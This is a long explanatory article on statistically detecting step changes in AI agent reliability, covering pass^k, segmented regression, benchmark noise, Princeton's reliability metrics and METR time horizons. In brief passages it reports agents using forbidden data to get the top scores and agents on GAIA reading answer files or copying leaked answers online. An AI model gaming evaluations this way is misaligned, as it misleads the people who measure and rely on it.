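# How to identify and measure step changes in the reliability of AI agents

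## What a step change in agent reliability is

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text) combined with software that lets it use tools and take many steps toward a goal. Agents fix bugs in software, change customers' bookings and analyze data. A step change in an agent's reliability is a change in its performance too abrupt for the earlier trend and ordinary noise to explain. Developers announce such changes with new models, and users report both sudden improvements and sudden declines, sometimes within a few weeks. Anyone checking such a report has to decide what to measure and know how large a difference chance alone would produce.

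The software around the model, which engineers call a scaffold or harness, consists of the instructions, the tools, the memory handling and the control loop that determines when the work continues. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as a model paired with a scaffold, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition. On this definition, a new version of the scaffold makes a new agent, even if the model stays the same.

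### Capability and reliability

An agent's capability is what it can do at least some of the time, and its reliability is how consistently and predictably it does those things, including when conditions change slightly. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) report only an average success rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain that this average cannot show reliability. It can be the same for an agent that always fails on the same recognisable tasks, which people can keep for themselves, and one that fails unpredictably, so that people can't tell which tasks to give it. The average also counts an unfinished answer and a deleted file as the same failure. Borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which they measure with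 twelve metrics.

Consistency is the easiest of these to put in a formula. Researchers who test code generation have long used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. The two are equal when k = 1.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their attempts on a set of ten tasks. Agent A always solves six of the tasks and never solves the other four. Agent B has a 60% chance of success on each attempt at any task. Over five attempts per task, A scores 60% on both pass@5 (at least one attempt succeeds) and pass^5 (all five succeed). B scores 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, on pass@5 and 0.6⁵, or 8%, on pass^5. If an update turned B into A, reliability would increase very sharply while the average success rate stayed at 60%.

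Real models differ in this way. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and requests for access. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of attempts and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, in 57.4%. GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks on every attempt and failed 147 on every attempt. Kimi-K3 passed 68 every time and failed 31 every time. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.9% on pass^20, and Kimi-K3 scored 17.6%.

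The choice of formula slightly affects estimates of pass^k. For a task with c successes in n runs, the unbiased estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With 6 successes in 8 runs and k = 2, that is 15/28, or 54%. Squaring the success rate gives 56%, which is slightly too high. Li and colleagues accept this bias because the unbiased estimate is zero for every task with fewer than k successes. Counting only the tasks passed in all 20 of 20 runs gives 45.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 13.4% for Kimi-K3. The ranking is the same with either formula, but switching formulas partway through a series would produce a small step even if no agent's reliability had changed.

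### Level shifts, slope changes and thresholds

People use "step change" for three things. A level shift is a one-off jump or drop, after which the earlier rate of progress resumes. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress. The third is steady progress that crosses a threshold at which the agent becomes useful, so it feels like a jump to the people who start using it.

One equation covers level shifts and slope changes:

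y = a + bt + c·1[t ≥ τ] + d(t − τ)·1[t ≥ τ] + noise

Here y is measured performance at time t, a is the starting level, and b is the rate of progress before the break. The term 1[t ≥ τ] equals 0 before the breakpoint date τ and 1 from then on. The size of the level shift is c, and d is the change in slope, so the new rate is b + d.

Suppose performance was improving by one point a month before the break. With c = 6 and d = 0, it jumps six points at the breakpoint and stays six points above the old trend, as if six months of progress had arrived at once. With c = 0 and d = 1, there is no jump, but performance then improves by two points a month, so the gap from the old trend reaches six points after six months and twelve after a year. The two cases are hard to tell apart soon after a break, although they imply very different forecasts.

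Statisticians call the method segmented regression and developed much of it to evaluate public policies. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a study of learning lost when schools closed during the COVID-19 pandemic, uses the same equation and notes that the slopes require at least two observations on each side of the break. In practice, two points give a very poor estimate of a slope. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) adds that analysts should propose the form of the expected change before they fit it, and warns of autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring observations to resemble each other. Successive models from one developer share data, methods and staff, so ten of them probably carry less information than ten independent observations.

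Unlike a school closure, a change in AI agents often has no known date. An analyst who picks the break date τ by looking for the largest jump in a graph will find one even in pure noise. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems judge research experiments, shows one way to deal with this. It tried a break at every release date with at least three models on each side, fitted separate lines before and after, and chose the date where the two lines improved most on a single line. It then resampled the data 1,000 times and chose the date again each time, so its intervals for the growth rate include the uncertainty about when the break happened.

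For progress that crosses a threshold, c and d are both zero. In a task with 50 steps that must all be right, the chance of finishing is the success rate per step raised to the 50th power if errors are independent and the agent cannot repair them. The last column of the table is for an agent that immediately notices and repairs half of its errors.

| Success per step | Whole task, no repair | Whole task, half of errors repaired |
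|---|---|---|
| 96% | 13% | 36% |
| 97% | 22% | 47% |
| 98% | 36% | 61% |
| 99% | 61% | 78% |

Suppose an agent's success rate per step rises steadily from 96% to 99%, by one percentage point every six months. If the agent can't correct failed steps, its success rate on a whole 50-step task rises by 9 points, then 15, then 24. Suppose also that a manager delegates these tasks only when the agent is more likely than not to finish them. She delegates none when the per-step rate is 98% and all of them when it reaches 99%, so her usage records show a sudden jump. All three measures are accurate, but only usage contains a break, so an analyst has to say which measure they are using before claiming to have found one.

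*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to task length. An agent with a constant success rate p per step completes tasks of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps half of the time, which is about 34 steps at 98% and 69 at 99%. The length of task an agent can complete may therefore grow exponentially even as the gains in per-step success rate shrink.

If an agent can repair half its errors, raising its accuracy per step from 98% to 99% adds 17 points to its success rate instead of 24. Learning to repair errors can also cause a jump by itself. An agent at 98% that learns to repair half its errors goes from 36% to 61% without becoming more accurate per step, and a better checking routine in the scaffold could do this without a new model. Wang and colleagues model a slower kind of recovery, in which an error contaminates the run and may later become fatal.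 In their illustrative example, which doesn't describe an actual agent, a clean run has a 3% chance per step of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps with no recovery, and about 60% survive if a contaminated run has a 25% chance of recovering at each step.

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using a language model to annotate them. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample leaves out runs in which a repair worked, so it cannot give a general rate of recovery.

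The independence assumption is less well supported. Sinha and colleagues gave models a simple running-sum task, supplied the plan and all the necessary facts, and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did on later turns. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. Task length can also affect accuracy. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments on two open models. In each experiment, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the early steps that both versions shared. Much of this drop came from the longer lists of data in the prompt.

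Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed as a baseline that an agent fails at a constant rate for each minute a human would need to do the task. He later concluded that the rate falls as a task goes on, but Zhao proves that success rates for tasks of different lengths cannot establish this if each task is run only once. If tasks differ in difficulty and each has its own constant failure rate, the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier ones, so the average rate appears to fall although no single task's rate does. Repeated runs of the same task help, given further assumptions. The 50-step example shows that a gradual change can have an abrupt effect, but it is a poor tool for forecasting a particular agent's reliability.

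### How noise imitates a step

Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks in March and 68 of 100 in April, with one run per task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard calculation. The standard error of a success rate p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 4.9 points for March and 4.7 for April. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or 6.8 points. The 8-point gain is about 1.2 times that. If the agent had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in four. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the usual 5% level would require about 560 tasks in each month.

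Someone who follows twenty benchmarks at that 5% level should also expect about one false step at every comparison.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured part of this noise directly. They ran six pairings of model and scaffold at two levels of sampling randomness, ten times each, on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. One agent's scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. Setting sampling randomness to zero did not remove the variation, because the test environment and the software that runs the model also introduce some.

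The noise in an agent's measured score has two sources. The agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, and a different set of tasks might have been easier or harder. Running each task several times reduces only the first kind of noise. In Miller's worked example, where the agent's chance of success is spread evenly across tasks from 0% to 100%, two runs per task cut the variance by a third compared with a single run, and four cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

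Pairing accounts for variation among tasks by giving both agents the same tasks and comparing their results on each one. In the earlier example, with scores of 60 and 68, suppose the April agent solves ten tasks that the March agent missed and fails two that the March agent solved. The standard error of the difference falls to 3.4 points, and the gain is 2.4 standard errors. If the April agent instead gains 24 tasks and loses 16, the standard error is 6.3 points and the gain is only 1.3 standard errors. Published scores usually give only the totals, which are the same in both cases, so a reader often cannot tell which case applies.

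The remedies work best together. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) reports that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference between two typical models is 11 points with neither remedy, 8 with either one, and 2 to 4 with both. Pairing also works for measuring reliability itself. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies paired tests to repeated runs to detect which tasks an agent now does more consistently and which it does less consistently.

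Error bars can be too small when tasks come in related groups, such as several faults in the same program, because each related task adds less information than a fresh one would. On a reading test with grouped questions, Miller found that true standard errors were up to three times as large as those calculated as if the questions were independent. An easy safeguard is to compare an agent with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, which runs two samples from one unchanged model through the whole procedure. If the procedure reports a change between them, it is faulty.

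### Where the evidence comes from, and what may have changed

Four kinds of evidence bear on claims of a step change. Benchmark series apply the same test to successive models, which gives dates and error bars. Some express the result as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. Task-completion studies measure whether work gets done, and how fast, when people use agents or delegate tasks to them. User reports appear first and cover real work, but their writers are self-selected and read one another's reports. Many programmers described a turning point in such reports in late 2025. Usage records show what people delegate. Usage can jump when agents become reliable enough for a task, even if benchmark scores rise steadily, but it can also jump after a price cut.

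A real change may have come from any of five sources, and attribution means determining how much each contributed.

When reliability changes suddenly, people usually suspect the model first, since new models are announced on a known date. The scaffold can matter as much. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, cite an experiment by Lewis (2026), who kept the model fixed and changed only how the scaffold managed a tight limit on text. The number of tasks solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. The cause may also be the serving system, the computers and software that deliver a hosted model to its users. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed their agents' versions and their models' names, but the provider could still change the build, load or routing behind a name at any time, and they had no record of whether it did.

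The test can also change, through new tasks, a repaired grader or a new way around the rules. In the same study, agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Ten of 312 runs used data that the rules didn't allow, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Excluding them lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770. If a test began checking for this kind of violation, its top score would drop even though no agent had changed.

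Lastly, users change. They learn to write better instructions, or they grow confident and attempt harder work, in which case their success rate may fall even as the agent improves. Wording alone makes a difference. In *New Paper*, their plain-language account of the Princeton study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan report that performance drops substantially when testers rephrase instructions without changing the meaning.

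The effects of the five sources are not always additive. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka moved three agents to a larger model from the same family, all three improved on average, but one gained more than twice as much as either of the others. The new model's contribution therefore depended on the scaffold.

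## Princeton's measurements: accuracy rose faster than reliability

A sudden gain in agents' reliability should show up in repeated tests of successive models. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran such tests and found that accuracy climbed steadily while reliability improved only slightly. Their preprint covers 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and late 2025. The final version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers count each reasoning setting as a separate model, so GPT-5.2 appears twice in the final list.

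### The tests

GAIA, one of the two benchmarks, is a set of questions that require a general assistant to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds into a short answer. The study uses 165 of them. In τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k, the agent changes flight bookings for simulated customers under an airline's rules. A run succeeds only if the database ends in the correct state. Rabanser and colleagues kept 26 of the 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24.

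Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The testers then changed those conditions in three ways. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. They renamed fields and changed date formats in the tools. They injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into tool calls at a rate of 0.2. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the records of the runs for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

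Some of these disturbances are milder than they sound. In Rabanser and colleagues' pseudocode for the faults, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail for 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of faulty calls, so the agent receives an error on only about 2% of its calls. A paraphrase can even make a task easier. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one of its paraphrases mentions France and Paris.

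### Twelve metrics and a total

In this study, consistency means that an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness means that small changes in conditions don't lower its success rate. Predictability means that its stated confidence indicates when it is right. Safety means only that its failures do little damage. In the table, p is the share of runs of a task that succeed, and an outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

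| Dimension | Metric | Score (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)² |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 − average distance between the action frequencies of two runs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average number of edits that turn one run's action sequence into another's, divided by the longer length |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
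| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with altered formats ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy with paraphrases ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and success rate, within bands of similar confidence |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
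| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)² |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 − average weight of the worst violation, in tasks that have one |

The weights for violations are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. According to Princeton University's *Methodology* page, the two action metrics compare only successful runs.

The consistency score is the average of outcome, actions and resources, with the two action metrics averaged first so that they don't count double. Robustness is the average of its three metrics. Predictability is the Brier score alone, which already reflects calibration and discrimination. Total reliability is the average of these three dimensions. On Princeton's *GPT-5.5* page for τ-bench, for example, consistency is 0.839, predictability 0.844 and robustness 0.973, which gives a total of 0.89.

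Safety has a separate score, which is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, each time with the worst consequences, would still score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint and leave it out of the total because an average would hide such rare disasters.

A reviewer on the platform PREreview objects to the preprint's equal weights because, in financial services, a broken rule does far more harm than uneven use of computing power. The reviewer also found no guidance on choosing other weights. Rabanser and colleagues present equal weights as a default and advise users to look at the individual metrics that matter to them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts their metrics but rejects any composite score, and has testers set a minimum for each result before the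 runs begin.

### Outcome consistency and its dependence on accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics so that higher accuracy would not automatically mean higher reliability. In the preprint, they calculated outcome consistency by dividing the variance of a task's outcomes by p(1 − p), the largest variance possible at success rate p, and subtracting the result from 1. They set negative values to 0.

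If an agent solves a task in three of five runs, p is 0.6. The sample variance is 0.3 and p(1 − p) is 0.24, so the formula gives 1 − 0.3/0.24 = −0.25, which becomes 0. Any other mix of successes and failures in five runs gives the same result.

| Successes in five runs | Preprint's formula | Final formula, (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

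The preprint's score was therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Older results match this definition. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page, which covers the model at its highest reasoning setting, gives 0.538 for the 26 checked τ-bench tasks, which equals 14/26.

Four readers (Ben Crestel, Davi Valério, Jonathan Almeida and Adriana Prado) independently reported the error. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with current results, the team traces it to the sample variance, which divides by one less than the number of runs. That explanation is incomplete, because dividing by the full number of runs makes the variance of yes-or-no outcomes exactly p(1 − p), so the ratio would be 1 and every mixed task would still score 0. The final formula fixes the error by dividing by 0.25, the largest variance at any success rate, instead of p(1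 − p).

With that denominator, the score depends on accuracy. An agent with average accuracy A can't score below (2A − 1)², however randomly it behaves. The minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy and 0.64 at 90%. It rises again for very weak agents, because they fail consistently. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent, at 12.9%, ties for the highest outcome consistency (0.84) with three agents that are 68.5% to 79.2% accurate. An agent at 34.4% accuracy scores only 0.58. A weak agent that learned to solve some of the tasks some of the time would therefore appear to become less reliable.

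The metric is still useful for comparing agents of similar accuracy. Agents A and B from the earlier example both succeed in 60% of attempts, but over many runs they would score 1 and 0.04.

Outcome consistency also depends on the number of runs per task. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but a few runs rarely split evenly between success and failure, so its expected score is 1/5 with five runs and 1/3 with three. The current τ-bench figures fit three runs per task, not five. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs, and its outcome consistency of 0.829 is the score for 21 tasks with unanimous results and 5 with split results, at three runs each. Comparing a five-run score with a three-run score could therefore suggest an improvement where there was none.

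### What improved and what did not

The tracker's 15 agents have accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0%, averaged over the two benchmarks, and reliability totals from 0.69 to 0.87. Across these agents, a ten-point increase in accuracy is associated with about 0.03 more reliability. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's small set of permitted actions makes steady behavior easier, whereas agents use the open web on GAIA. According to Princeton University, the 2026 models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are more accurate than older models but no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

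How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale. The agent with the lowest total reliability score (0.69) fails 83.3% of its runs, and the agent with the highest (0.87) fails 25.4%. The second agent's failure rate is 70% lower, and its shortfall from perfect reliability is 58% lower. Reliability still lags when measured this way, but by much less than it appears to on a graph of the raw scores. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that a straight line through the preprint's results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They reject this projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

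Agents that can solve a task often fail it on another attempt, and outcome consistency on the tracker runs from 0.55 to 0.87. All 15 agents score higher for consistency in the mix of their actions than in the order. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents reliably pick similar kinds of action but vary the sequence. Some of this difference comes from the measures themselves, since two runs with the same sequence must have the same mix, but two runs with the same mix can differ in sequence. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, but a small model that failed the same tasks every time would also score as consistent.

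Most agents have robustness scores close to 1 for injected faults and altered formats, though the low effective rate of faults may explain some of that. Scores for paraphrased instructions vary more, from 0.76 to 0.96. When the wording changed, most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. An agent that reads a GAIA question slightly differently can run a different web search, and its later steps then build on the mistake.

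Results on predictability were mixed. Calibration improved in recent models, most clearly in Anthropic's Claude family, although all agents remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but mostly stagnated or worsened on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, scores 0.54 on discrimination, where guessing would score 0.5. Its users can learn roughly how often it fails, but they get almost no warning about which answers are wrong.

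The PREreview reviewer objected that self-reported confidence is a weak measure, because models are often badly calibrated and the wording of the question can change the answer. Rabanser and colleagues defend the choice as practical, because people who use a model through a standard interface usually can't see its internal probabilities, and separate judges add cost and delay.

A more serious problem is that the Brier score rises with accuracy even if an agent's confidence never changes. The τ-bench results on Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* page for GPT-5.5 and for GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning show how much this can matter.

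| τ-bench, 26 checked tasks | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.804 | 0.839 |
| Predictability | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Robustness | 0.922 | 0.973 |
| Total reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Almost two thirds of the rise in the total comes from predictability, but greater accuracy alone could have produced most of the gain in the predictability score. An agent that stated the same 87.5% confidence after every task would score 0.69 at GPT-5.2's accuracy and 0.83 at GPT-5.5's, nearly the same as the real scores. GPT-5.5 was still better at telling its successes from its failures, with discrimination up from 0.57 to 0.72.

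The same dependence appears across the whole tracker. Accuracy has a correlation of 0.93 with predictability and 0.54 with consistency. Predictability also varies far more between agents than the other two dimensions, from 0.43 to 0.84, so it largely determines the ranking despite the equal weights. The PREreview reviewer had asked whether correlated metrics were being counted twice, and Rabanser and colleagues list the interaction of the dimensions as an open question. If better accuracy raises the total by arithmetic, everything else must have improved less than the total suggests, so this overlap does not support the idea that reliability kept pace with accuracy.

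Rabanser and colleagues also argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy, because agents with equal accuracy can still differ in how predictably they fail. They accept that an agent capable enough never to fail would be reliable, but today's agents are far from that point.

On safety, the newest models break fewer rules than earlier ones, and the most common violation is a wrong charge or refund. GPT-4o judges how severe the violations are, and the PREreview reviewer pointed out that nobody had established how reliable its judgments are. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the problem and plan to check them against human judgments.

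### Faulty answer keys and leaked answers

Princeton University also published results for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting on all 50 τ-bench airline tasks, including the 24 with wrong answer keys, contradictory rules or ambiguous descriptions. Its *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page for the full set reports an accuracy of 51.6%, compared with 67.7% on the checked tasks. Calibration was also lower (0.676 compared with 0.810), as was total reliability (0.76 compared with 0.81).

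A wrong answer key makes a competent agent look overconfident, because the agent solves the task, says so, and is marked wrong. It affects consistency less, because an agent that gives the same correct answer five times is marked wrong all five times. Rabanser and colleagues saw this pattern in their results. Predictability and safety were better on the checked tasks for almost all the agents, while consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve. The 24 excluded tasks may also be harder, so wrong keys may not explain the whole difference. Still, if a benchmark's maintainers removed such tasks between two model releases, measured reliability could jump by 0.05 with no change in any agent.

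While preparing the final version of its paper, Princeton University's team found that agents taking the GAIA benchmark could reach the correct answers in a file stored beside the task, and that many went straight to copies of the answers online. File names also revealed which benchmark the agents were taking. The team fixed these leaks and added a missing software component whose absence had made every task with an Excel spreadsheet fail. The leaks would have raised scores and the missing component would have lowered them, so a difference between an agent's GAIA results in the preprint and the final version can't count as a change in the agent.

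### What a slow average can hide

Fifteen models are too few to locate a break in the trend with any confidence, especially since the final list has none released between May 22 and November 24, 2025. Part of the rise over time also reflects a different selection of models, because four of the eight earlier models are small ones built for speed and low cost, compared with one of the seven later models. Rabanser and colleagues set sampling randomness to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't allow this and ran at their default settings, which would tend to make the newer models look less consistent.

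An average over all models can also hide a jump between two of them. GPT-5.5's accuracy on τ-bench is 19 points higher than that of GPT-5.2, a model only four months older. With three runs of each task, chance variation between runs gives that difference a standard error of about 4 points, so the improvement on these 26 tasks is almost certainly real. For airline tasks in general, the standard error could be as large as 12 points, because another 26 tasks might have favored the older model. The cause is also uncertain, because Rabanser and colleagues list GPT-5.5 without a reasoning setting, and some of the gain could come from longer reasoning.

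The two models' outcome consistency differs by a single task, with 21 unanimous results instead of 20. Averages like these detect step changes poorly. The paired tests in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* use more of the information. McNemar's test counts the tasks that an agent newly solves on every run and those it no longer solves on every run. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the number of successes on each task, so it can also detect partial improvements.

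The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion, because neither benchmark tests sustained work on a large software project. Programming agents could improve sharply with almost no change in either result. Rabanser and colleagues also gave every model the same scaffold on each benchmark. This makes it easier to attribute differences to the models, but leaves out commercial products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, whose developers adapt the scaffold to their own models. The researchers warn that other scaffolds could produce quite different results.

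Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, partly filled this gap. The group, which includes several of the Princeton authors, applied four of the metrics to Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, with five OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The agents had to reproduce the results of published research from its code and data, on 39 tasks with five runs each. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent. This is partly a mathematical effect of high accuracy, since the agents succeeded in 93% of runs on average, and at that accuracy the final Princeton formula can't give a consistency score below 0.74.

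Their stated confidence averaged only 32.1%, and it was no better than guessing at separating correct answers from wrong ones. The Princeton team had found severe overconfidence on τ-bench. Calibration therefore seems to depend heavily on the task and the scaffold, so a step change in calibration after a product update would not by itself show that the model was the cause.

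## METR's time horizon: faster growth since 2024

Neither benchmark in the Princeton study requires hours of continuous work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tracked agents on longer tasks since 2025, and its results are the best-known evidence that progress sped up in 2024. METR expresses each agent's performance as a time horizon, measured in human working time. A graph of these horizons against release dates gets steeper, but it is much less clear when the change happened and how large it was. Some of the change may come from the tasks METR used rather than the agents.

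### How METR estimates a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks that a program can score, most of them software tasks. The 66 shortest, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take one minute to about 30 hours. The remaining seven, from a collection called RE-Bench, are research-engineering problems that take eight hours each.

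METR then timed skilled people on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a task in METR's later set of 228 typically has about four human attempts. For 29% of those tasks, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate instead.

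Next, each agent attempts each task several times without help. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and p/(1 − p) is the odds. α measures the agent's strength, and β measures how quickly its success declines as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the odds are 4, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − ln 4)/β). The ratio between the two horizons depends only on β.

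*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The 50% horizon is about four times as long, or two doublings, so β is about 0.7 and the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. On this curve, the agent has a 33% chance of success on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task. It reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person about 36 seconds or less.

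Horizon estimates at success rates far from 50% depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that even the 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

The gap was wider for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists its horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Its 50% horizon was 2.3 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but its 80% horizon was only 1.7 times as long. Two models are too few to establish a trend, however, and over their whole series Kwa and colleagues found nearly identical doubling times of 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 days for the 80% horizon.

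If the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, the curve of success rate against task length moves toward longer tasks without becoming steeper. An agent then becomes more dependable on tasks of any given length, but there is still a wide range of lengths at which it succeeds only some of the time. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope, each doubling of the horizon also doubles the odds of success, so the success rate on 15-minute tasks would rise from 80% to 89% after one doubling and 94% after two. Tasks at which an agent succeeds half of the time would reach 80% after two doublings, which would take 14 months if horizons double every seven months, or about seven months if they double every 3.6 months.

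Nguyen and Fithian found that agents also tend to get the same result each time they repeat a METR task. If repeated runs were independent and success depended only on an agent's strength and a task's length, all the runs would agree for about 60% of agent-task pairs. In METR's data, they agreed for 83%. The time horizon therefore depends largely on which tasks an agent can solve, and less on luck between runs.

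### Estimates of the growth rate

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 leading models from 2019 to 2025 and found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. They noted that growth might have accelerated in 2024. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, many of them because a description was confusing, a scoring program had errors or agents could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

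| Task set | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, 170 tasks | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 3.3 times |
| First set | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Version 1.1, 228 tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| First set | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | Leading models | 3.6 months | 10 times |

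On both of the older task sets, growth looks faster when the fit starts later, as it would if the trend were bending upward. These estimates aren't independent, because every longer series also includes the models since 2024. The rate over the whole period doesn't show the bend. METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so it joined their old estimates to the new ones. The doubling time stayed at 196 days, though the combined points lay slightly further from a straight line than before.

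Changing the task set changed the estimates considerably, although the agents were the same. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. Between the first GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5, the horizon doubled every 188 days on the first set and every 148 days on version 1.1. METR suspects that the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It also switched testing software at the same time, but found that this had a relatively small effect.

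For models since 2023, METR's 95% intervals are 129 to 211 days on the first set and 107 to 161 days on version 1.1, so they overlap widely. METR gave no intervals for the two estimates since 2024, which are based on even fewer models.

### Dating the break

*I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fits two straight lines to the logarithms of record-setting horizons, using software to choose the date that separates them. The best-fitting date is March 2024 for the 50% horizon and April 2024 for the 80% horizon. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, puts the break in October 2024 and estimates that growth was 40% faster afterward.

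Two lines nearly always fit better than one, even if nothing happened. The LessWrong post therefore compares the fits with the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, which penalizes a model for each parameter it adds. For a least-squares fit,

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

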